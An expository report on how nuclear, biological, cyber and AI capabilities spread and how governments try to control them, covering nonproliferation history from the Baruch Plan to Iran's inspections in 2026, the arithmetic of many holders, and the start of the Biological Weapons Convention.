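# The spread of nuclear, biological, cyber and AI capabilities, and what it does to government control

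## What spreads, to whom, and how governments control it

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to new holders, meaning states, groups or people who could not use it before. In arms control, the word first meant the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and diplomats later widened it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles and other systems that deliver them, and describes their proliferation as a threat to international peace and security. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also use the word for the spread of AI models. Nonproliferation is policy that aims to keep a capability from reaching new holders.

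When one foreign state holds a weapon, a government knows whom to watch, threaten and negotiate with. Much of ordinary foreign policy stops working if ten thousand people hold the weapon and the government can't identify most of them. How much stops working depends on what newcomers need to acquire the capability and who they are.

Some capabilities depend on a chokepoint, an input that is necessary, scarce and visible enough for a government to control. The standard example is the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. An input must meet all three conditions. Every weapons laboratory needs electricity, for example, but no government can ration it against those laboratories alone. Computer code is even harder to control because, as Nye (2017) observed in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, any number of people can write or buy a few lines of malicious code.

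Control is harder still when a capability is dual-use, meaning that the same material, equipment or knowledge can serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Security Council acknowledged this problem in the preamble to its resolution, asking states not to hamper peaceful cooperation in the name of nonproliferation and not to use peaceful purposes as a cover for weapons work. Nye gives the example of a program that wipes a lost phone, which protects the owner but can also be used for extortion. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Use-Misuse Tradeoff" for AI, in which removing a system's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

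### AI models and their weights

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs of modern AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

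A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and lets customers send in requests can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights instead, the model becomes open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it without theft or smuggling. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that publication ends all of the developer's controls at once and that the developer cannot undo it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decentralised power and easier safety research among the benefits of open-weight models, and puts advanced ones only several months behind the best proprietary models.

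### States, groups and individuals

The Security Council's resolution distinguishes states from "non-State actors", meaning any individual or entity that does not act under a state's lawful authority. For questions of control, it helps to divide non-state actors further into organised groups and individuals, because they differ in what they can spend, what they want and what they stand to lose.

In 2024, RAND published a scale that ranks attacks on an organisation's computer systems by the attackers' resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce it.

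| People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
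| 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budgets span a factor of a million. They apply to break-ins and thefts, so they are not estimates of what a biological weapon would cost. Money is also a crude measure, and Zhang proposes six attributes for telling attackers apart: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone biologist with years to spare can surpass a rich gang on three of the six. The RAND scale makes an exception for insiders, placing a disgruntled employee beside the criminal syndicates because legitimate access makes up for having no team and little money.

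Retaliation can threaten a state's territory, its economy and its rulers' hold on power. Nye argues that an attack can also hurt the attacker without any retaliation, which he calls entanglement. A Chinese attack that crippled the American power grid would damage China too, because the two economies depend on each other. North Korea is less exposed because it trades little. Nye quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden, who worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose."

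Organised groups vary more in their motives. Criminals want income, so a defence that wastes their time can make the crime unprofitable. Terrorist networks want political effect or, in some cases, martyrdom, and the threat of death does not deter people who seek martyrdom. Both kinds of group have leaders, bank transfers and supply lines that police and intelligence services can track.

An individual has no army and can be imprisoned, so in one sense he is more exposed than any state. But he is hard to detect, because he need not recruit anyone, move much money or explain himself, and his motive may be too private to guess. Chan argues in *AI risks from non-state actors* that AI may now put capabilities once limited to militaries and other large state actors within reach of small, non-expert groups and even single people. If Chan is right, the danger these groups and individuals pose depends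 less on their resources than it once did, and they are the actors governments are least able to observe.

It can be hard to tell state actors from private ones. According to Nye, "Guccifer 2.0", who called himself a Romanian blogger and released Democratic Party emails in 2016, seems to have been a front for Russian intelligence. A state that hides behind a private person is harder to identify but still has a state's budget.

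### Deny, dissuade, deter, defend

A government facing a dangerous capability can deny it to others, dissuade them from wanting it, deter them from using it, or defend against its use. In the context of proliferation, denial means preventing others from acquiring the capability. Strategists also use the term "deterrence by denial" to mean defending so well that an attack looks futile, which belongs with defence.

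To keep a capability from spreading, governments need a chokepoint they can control and a good deal of administration around it. Resolution 1540 requires every state to account for and guard sensitive materials, police its borders against trafficking, control exports and their financing, and ban non-state actors from making or acquiring these weapons. The Security Council binds governments, which in turn bind the firms and people on their territory. Zheng Lefeng, in the same collection as Chan, credits this kind of system with keeping nuclear capabilities from non-state actors even though its main treaty dealt with states. He doubts that it would work for AI, because models, data and computing power are spread across the civilian economy. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, notes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprint that lets inspectors find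 a nuclear plant.

Capabilities spread to many holders because a chokepoint has failed, and the number of holders is rarely what causes the failure. But if the capability can be copied, each new holder is also a possible supplier, so one failure can lead to further spread. A person who passes on a file still has it, whereas a state that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has one kilogram less. Bernardi and colleagues add that falling development costs would push a government towards supervising ever smaller AI developers, perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

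Dissuasion aims to reduce the desire for a capability, and it usually requires a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the largest example, states without nuclear weapons forswear them in return for access to civil nuclear technology, among other things. A bargain can also rest on a threat. In 2015, with American sanctions in prospect, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or support cyber theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage, a category that China had previously refused to recognise. Nye thought the agreement changed China's declared policy, but he left open how far it changed behaviour. The deal needed two parties who could speak for their countries, and of all the requirements, this one fails most completely when a capability spreads to many people. A government cannot negotiate a treaty with ten thousand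 strangers, and paying off each person who threatened to build a weapon would encourage more people to make the threat. Moral revulsion against such weapons still restrains most people at that scale, but not the few who pose the danger.

Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that an act will bring them more harm than benefit. It requires an enemy whom the government can identify and who has something to lose. The source of a nuclear weapon is relatively easy to identify, because only nine states have them and the isotopes in each state's material are fairly well known. Hackers are harder to identify. After thieves took 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many observers blamed Russia, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Nye warns against overstating this problem, because attribution is a matter of degree, attackers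 can never be sure how well they have hidden, and deterring crime has always been useful without being perfect. His argument is reasonable for burglary or fraud, where society can tolerate some undeterred offenders, but it is much weaker for a capability that lets a single offender kill thousands.

Defence takes time and money, but it doesn't require the enemy to do anything. A patched computer resists an intruder whether he is a spy or a teenager. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish two stages of defence, using the example of a criminal who writes deceptive emails with an AI model to get into a company's systems. The company can train its staff to spot the emails, to make a break-in less likely, and put false documents on its servers, to make a successful break-in less harmful. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, whoever the attacker is. Some resilience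 measures are cheap, such as teaching sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellite positioning fails, and some are expensive, such as storing spare industrial generators and transformers.

Nye judged that good cyber defences stop most unsophisticated attackers, but that at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence services will get through. Defence therefore works best against small or anonymous attackers, whom deterrence is least able to stop, provided that they stay unsophisticated. But defences have to be funded before attackers gain the capability, which may not happen, and the cost grows with the number of targets worth attacking.

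### The arithmetic of many holders

A short formula shows why numbers matter even if almost every holder is peaceful. Suppose that each of N holders has the same chance p of using a capability in a given year, and that each decides independently of the others. The chance that one holder abstains is 1 − p. The chance that all of them abstain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one use in the year is

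1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each holder of a weapon has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate. With nine holders, the number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of at least one use is about 0.09% a year. With 10,000 holders it is about 63%, and the expected number of uses is one a year. To bring the risk from 10,000 holders down to that from nine, each holder's annual chance of use would have to fall to about 1 in 11 million. Denial limits the number of holders, as does dissuasion, which reduces the number who seek the capability. Deterrence lowers each holder's chance of use, but no government has a way to make 10,000 unknown people a thousand times less likely to use a weapon.

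The assumptions are strong. Holders are not independent, because a war or a shared ideology can move many of them at once. In the extreme case, where either all holders act in the same year or none do, the annual chance of use is 1 in 10,000 whether there is one holder or 10,000, but a year in which all 10,000 acted would be catastrophic.

The value of p also varies among holders. Suppose that 9,990 of the 10,000 would never use the capability and the other ten each have a 1 in 100 chance of using it each year. The annual risk is then a little under 10%, and taking the capability away from 9,000 of the harmless holders would not lower it. The number of holders can therefore overstate or understate the risk, and a government that can identify the ten is far better placed than one that knows only the total.

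The risk of a successful attack also depends on how often attempts succeed. If each of 10,000 holders has a one in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is 63%. If only one attempt in a hundred works, the annual chance of a successful attack is about 1%. The success rate depends on the attacker's skill, equipment and tools, and on the victim's defences. Uplift is researchers' term for how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with what was available before. A tool that raised the success rate from one in a hundred to one in ten would raise the annual risk from about 1% to about 9.5%, even if the number of holders and their intentions stayed the same.

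## Nuclear weapons since 1945: control through scarce material

The United States first tried to control the atomic bomb by keeping it secret, and then by offering to place it under an international authority. Both attempts had failed by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In the narrower approach that lasted, governments stopped trying to contain knowledge of the bomb and concentrated on controlling the few materials that can fuel one.

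### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

Efforts at secrecy began before anyone knew whether a bomb would work. In 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that releases a bomb's energy, but a group in Paris published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Katja Grace's verdict that Szilárd's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, went much further by censoring mail, housing its scientists in closed towns and telling most workers nothing about the purpose of their jobs.

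Soviet intelligence penetrated the American bomb project despite its secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear-security grantmaker, writes in the magazine Asterisk that a 1949 American intelligence report judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test. The test came months after the report. Spying only partly explains why it came so early. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Secrecy therefore protected the American monopoly for a few years at most, and a shortage of uranium delayed the Soviet programme more than a lack of knowledge did.

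In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, published a plan for controlling atomic energy. A board of advisers had written it, with David Lilienthal as chairman and J. Robert Oppenheimer as the leading scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from the fact that the same mines and plants can supply power stations or bombs. If each country owned its own, inspectors would have to judge what the owners intended. The board therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb fuel. A government that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, and everyone would see it. The authority would also distribute its plants among countries, so that a seizure in one would still leave plants in the others.

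President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea at the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and removed the veto that the Soviet Union could otherwise have used to block them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

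Moscow had several reasons to refuse. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. This was a fair reading of the timetable, since Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the United States still had bombs. The plan would also have opened a closed country to foreign inspectors. But better terms might not have persuaded Stalin. Some forty years later, in a passage Robichaud quotes, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

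### Kennedy's forecast

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Robichaud traces the warning to a secret study that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara expected eight new nuclear states by 1973, with many more to follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

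McNamara's list was China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight built weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, and two that were not on his list, Pakistan and North Korea. He was reasonably good at naming candidates. His larger error was predicting the second wave, which never came.

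In 1964, while officials worried about that wave, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much a newcomer could work out alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Three young physicists in all, with new doctorates and no weapons experience, tried to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. When they needed a test result, they described the test on paper and Livermore's experts told them what would have happened. They chose the plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two basic types, and finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work. The US government has released the laboratory's summary only with heavy deletions, but the remaining text indicates that the experts found the design credible.

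The exercise had limits. The physicists had computers and answers from experts that a poor country would have lacked, and nobody built the device. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article that bomb-making also depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Still, if three beginners could produce a plausible design in under three years, no government could expect secret designs to stop another from building a bomb. The exercise also let the physicists assume they had the plutonium, which is the hardest part.

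### Why the material was the chokepoint

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a very fast chain reaction. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile form. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is about 1% heavier. The two forms are chemically identical, so enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, requires sorting them by this small difference in weight. Most modern enrichment plants do this with fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, often thousands of them in sequence.

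Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. About 140 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment, roughly the level for a power station, 20 kg contains the same amount, so the plant has already removed 120 of the 139 kg of unwanted material. At 60% the figure is 1.7 kg, and at 90%, the usual level for weapons, it is 1.1 kg. A country that enriches uranium for electricity has therefore done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, and one that holds 60% material has done nearly all of it.

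Reactors turn some of the uranium-238 in their fuel into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind thick shielding.

The Manhattan Project's spending shows that the main difficulty was producing the nuclear material. More than four-fifths of the nearly $2 billion went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made enriched uranium and plutonium, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed and built the bombs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) points out that final assembly can also take place in small laboratories, whereas producing the material tends to require large buildings or leave detectable emissions. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on production.

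The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Some American critics have long called these thresholds too high, since a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

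Such small quantities are harder to control than the plants that produce them. An enrichment plant is hard to hide, but a few dozen kilograms of enriched uranium would fit in the boot of a car. Once a state has made the material, inspectors can keep track of it only by accounting for it continuously.

### A treaty, inspectors and a suppliers' club

By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this shared interest is why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded after the Baruch Plan had failed. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

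The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two groups. States that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not pass them on. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for civil nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, and any member may leave on three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and France and China stayed out until 1992. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a picket fence, which signals a boundary more than it blocks entry.

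Members without weapons must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. A government declares its nuclear material and sites. Inspectors then check the operating records, seal containers, install cameras and return periodically to check whether any material is missing. The agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount. For decades, inspectors mainly checked whether governments had told the truth about the sites they chose to declare.

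In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied with American help, which exposed a gap in export rules. In response, the main exporters began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and on the conditions for selling them, including IAEA safeguards in the buying country, and then write those conditions into their own export laws. The group works by consensus and its guidelines are voluntary. In 2008 it made an exception for India so that members could sell it civil nuclear goods.

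Both superpowers also pressed their allies not to acquire nuclear weapons, a method that works only on governments that depend on a protector. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact, and the United States offered protection on the condition that allies have no bombs of their own. South Korea abandoned a weapons effort in the 1970s after American officials threatened the alliance and loans for civil nuclear power. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan close a secret programme after one of its senior scientists defected.

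### Denial of supply or lack of demand

Robichaud argues that there are only nine nuclear states mainly because demand is low. In his account, the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. About two dozen countries keep some of the capacity to build one as a hedge, and countries of modest means such as Pakistan and North Korea built weapons once they were determined enough. If technical barriers were the main obstacle, Japan and Germany would have built nuclear weapons long before North Korea did.

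This argument is convincing for rich states with strong allies. Sweden ran a serious weapons programme in the 1950s and gave it up, although its engineers could have built a bomb. The argument is weaker for Libya and Iraq, which could not get what they needed to build one. Libya's ruler wanted a bomb for three decades and never came close. Iraq spent heavily in the 1980s and still had none when war began in 1991.

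The two explanations are also linked. Export controls and sanctions make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and a government that gives up because of the expense looks afterwards like one that never wanted it. Robichaud accepts that controls made a bomb more expensive while alliances reduced the benefit of having one. Delay is also useful in itself, because rulers change. Argentina and Brazil both ran programmes outside the treaty under military governments, and wound them down as civilians took over.

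No alliance can reassure a terrorist network as it can a state, and some groups have wanted nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in the 1990s, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo looked for it in Australia. No such group is known to have obtained a weapon or enough material for one. Groups and individuals lack nuclear weapons almost entirely because fissile material is scarce, and very little because they don't want them. The small number of nuclear states is therefore a doubtful guide to how far other capabilities will spread if they don't require an equally scarce ingredient.

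### Waltz and Sagan on whether more would be safer

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that war would become less likely if more states slowly acquired nuclear weapons. In his view, leaders miscalculate in conventional wars because they are unsure how much they would lose in defeat, but even a reckless ruler can see that attacking a nuclear state may destroy his own country. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack as long as some of it would survive a first strike. Waltz therefore expected nuclear weapons to make weak states more secure and their neighbours more cautious.

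Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book, replied that organisations, rather than states, control weapons. Armed forces follow routines, protect their budgets and hide their mistakes. Officers tend to see war as inevitable and may favour striking a rival before it is ready, as some American generals did in the early 1950s. A new nuclear state with a dominant army and little money might leave its weapons vulnerable or fit them with poor safety devices. Sagan had already documented a series of close calls in the American arsenal, even though the United States had far more money and experience.

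Waltz and Sagan could both cite the 1999 fighting in Kargil, a district of Kashmir, as evidence for their views. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, and more than a thousand soldiers died. Waltz emphasized that neither side escalated, while Sagan emphasized that Pakistan's army had started the operation, apparently believing that its bomb would protect it from a full Indian response.

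There has been no nuclear attack in the eighty years since Nagasaki, which supports Waltz's argument, but that record covers very few nuclear-armed countries, and some of the near misses ended well through luck. His argument also assumes that whoever holds the weapons has a country to lose, which a private group does not.

### Hidden programmes and private sellers

The control system was built around governments that declared their sites and guarded their own materials. From 1991 it met governments that did neither.

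After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a treaty member under regular inspection, had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Part of the programme used giant magnets, a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few people were looking for. The IAEA had inspected declared buildings at the main research centre while weapons work went on in others nearby. North Korea and Romania turned out to have separated plutonium without reporting it.

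The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which a state reports much more of its nuclear activity and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Robichaud counts 140 states that have brought it into force. Joining is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline.

In 1981 Israel bombed and destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was in plain view. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in a 2011 study that the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit more people and money to a nuclear programme that was now secret.

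The Soviet collapse posed the opposite problem, since the state that owned the weapons had disappeared. In December 1991 its arsenal lay in four new countries, along with hundreds of tonnes of fissile material, some of it behind padlocks and wire fences. The old system had relied on watching people and closing borders, and it broke down when guards went unpaid and borders opened. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, and the police found it by accident while arresting his neighbours.

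The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend defence money on the problem, starting with up to $400 million a year. Their programme paid for fences and accounting systems and helped dismantle missiles. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. Under a separate deal, the United States bought reactor fuel made by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads on their soil in return for aid and security assurances.

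The programme worked because the owners wanted help, and it weakened when Russia no longer did and ended most of the cooperation after 2012. Russia's invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 broke the assurances it gave Ukraine in 1994, which makes it harder to persuade another country to accept similar ones.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed that a private network could sell the means of making fissile material. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm involved in uranium enrichment, and he took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan. He used them to build the country's enrichment plant, then used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His partners ordered parts from workshops in countries including Malaysia and Turkey and shipped them through Dubai. Each part looked harmless enough to pass customs, and no exporter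 saw the whole order.

In October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December and handed over crates of equipment and a bomb design. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Robichaud thinks controls held up surprisingly well against the network. Libya's case supports this, since it had a design and thousands of components but no working plant. Iran and North Korea had more engineers and got much further. Investigators later found weapon designs in electronic form on computers belonging to Khan's associates, and nobody can be sure how many copies exist.

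Existing law did not fully cover Khan's business. Pakistan had not joined the treaty, and the treaty dealt with what governments did, so a trader could assemble an order in a country where no law forbade it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council formally closed this gap with Resolution 1540, which binds every state whether or not it has signed any treaty. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were making law for every country. The resolution set up a committee to read national reports but no inspectorate, so a poor state with a busy port may have the required law but too few customs officers to enforce it.

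North Korea was a harder case because detecting its program did not stop it. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, but the deal broke down in 2002 amid American accusations of secret enrichment. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Foreign governments knew throughout where the plutonium plant was, but they were unwilling to bomb it while North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and sanctions did not persuade its rulers to stop.

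### The position in late 2026

Inspectors have lost track of nuclear material in Iran. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of an IAEA report that describes how this happened. On 12 June 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared material. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, the United States struck three of them on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

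Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* repeats the agency's last estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025.

Inspectors have regained only some access. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 they had visited many of the sites that the strikes had missed, but not the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June an interim deal between Washington and Tehran led Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, to predict that inspectors would get in (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections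 Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). They had still not got in by 18 November, when Grossi said that the agency could not tell where the material was or what had happened to it (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The same article quoted an Iranian deputy foreign minister as refusing access until the war ended for good.

In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador blamed the strikes for the agency's loss of knowledge. The loss did follow the strikes, although Iran had been found in breach before the first bomb fell. The agency's report does not prove that Iran has diverted material to a weapon. But bombs are best at destroying large, fixed plants, while a stock of a few hundred kilograms can be moved, and the strikes ended the routine counting that had kept track of it.

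The disarmament side of the treaty's bargain has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May the treaty's members failed for the third time running to agree on a final document at their review conference. Negotiators seeking consensus had cut the draft's call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, along with any mention of North Korea's programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

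Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each failed over a single regional dispute. The treaty remains in force, and its inspections and export rules can continue without a final document. However, they depend on members believing that the bargain is worth keeping, and politicians in Iran are openly calling for withdrawal.

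### What AI may do to concealment and detection

The regime's future also depends on whether governments can still find hidden plants. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and those that help others find it. AI could advise less experienced engineers on plant design and supply some of the skill that once came only with practice. Combined with 3D printing, it might let a state make parts that export controls now stop it from buying. AI can also aid detection by searching satellite images for unusual buildings and trade records for suspicious orders. Allison and Herzog worry that inspectors will not keep pace, because commercial firms improve general-purpose AI continuously, while inspectors have tended to get new tools only after a crisis, such as those over Iraq's weapons programme and the Khan network.

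They illustrate the race with a model. Concealment starts at 20 points and detection at 50, on an abstract scale. Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, and detection rises in steps. About ten advanced states could start a secret programme, each with an assumed 0.5% chance a year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year in total. If q is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt, the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is

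R = the sum over ten years of 0.05 × (1 − q)

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

While detection is ahead of concealment, q is close to 1 and R barely grows. Once concealment is ahead, q soon drops to an assumed minimum of 10%, and R then grows by about 0.045 a year. In the slowest case, concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years. R reaches 0.17 over the remaining 3.7 years, which corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one undetected programme. The other results are calculated the same way.

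| Concealment technology doubles every | Detection improves at its past pace | Large, early investment in detection | Past pace, but more states try when hiding looks easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Allison and Herzog rightly offer the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. The bottom row depends heavily on its assumptions. Even with the large investment, detection reaches at most 82 points while concealment rises towards 120, so concealment must win. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of AI progress, and nobody has shown that a state's ability to hide an enrichment plant improves at the same rate. The plant would still need uranium, equipment and a building. Alexander Montgomery, whom they cite as a sceptic, argues that states may struggle to absorb new technology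 into nuclear programmes, as many did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because most countries already have people who use it.

The top two rows are more useful for policy because the timing of investment matters a great deal in those cases. In the model, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years can reduce risk more than doubling the upgrade's size would. The sensitivity tests also favour measures that keep some chance of detection however good concealment becomes, such as wider sampling for traces of nuclear material. The number of states tempted to try matters even more. To reduce it, the authors recommend security assurances, which Washington used with its allies in the 1970s.

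## Biological weapons, 1972 to 2022: a ban without inspection

Nuclear inspectors keep count of uranium and plutonium, but microbes aren't worth counting in the same way because they reproduce. A laboratory can grow more from one living sample, and a thief can take a speck without visibly reducing the stock. Many dangerous microbes also live in nature. Anthrax bacteria, for example, infect grazing animals, and their spores can survive in soil for decades. Firms openly sell the tanks and incubators that a weapons programme needs, which are also used to make vaccines and animal feed. Much of the work also looks the same, since a scientist testing a vaccine has to grow the microbe it protects against.

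Most biological agents also exist in nature, so a government that locked up every laboratory sample would still leave the natural sources. Smallpox is the main exception. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, and today only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, officially keep the virus.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks officials drew the wrong conclusion from this. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she traces the belief that biological weapons are easy partly to the nuclear case. People who see material as the barrier assume that a weapon made from freely available material must be easy to make. In her view, a nuclear programme faces two barriers, material and skill, while a biological one faces only skill, but of a harder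 kind. Living things react to small differences in their surroundings and handling, and experienced workers manage this largely through tacit knowledge. The skill is also specific to each organism, so years of work on anthrax help little with plague.

### The Convention and the Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germ weapons and would lose much if such weapons gave poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. This concern about proliferation made a general ban attractive to Washington.

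The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to the *BTWC Text* (1972). Members may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is legal depends on its intended use. The UN's disarmament office counts 189 member states and describes the treaty as the first to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention*).

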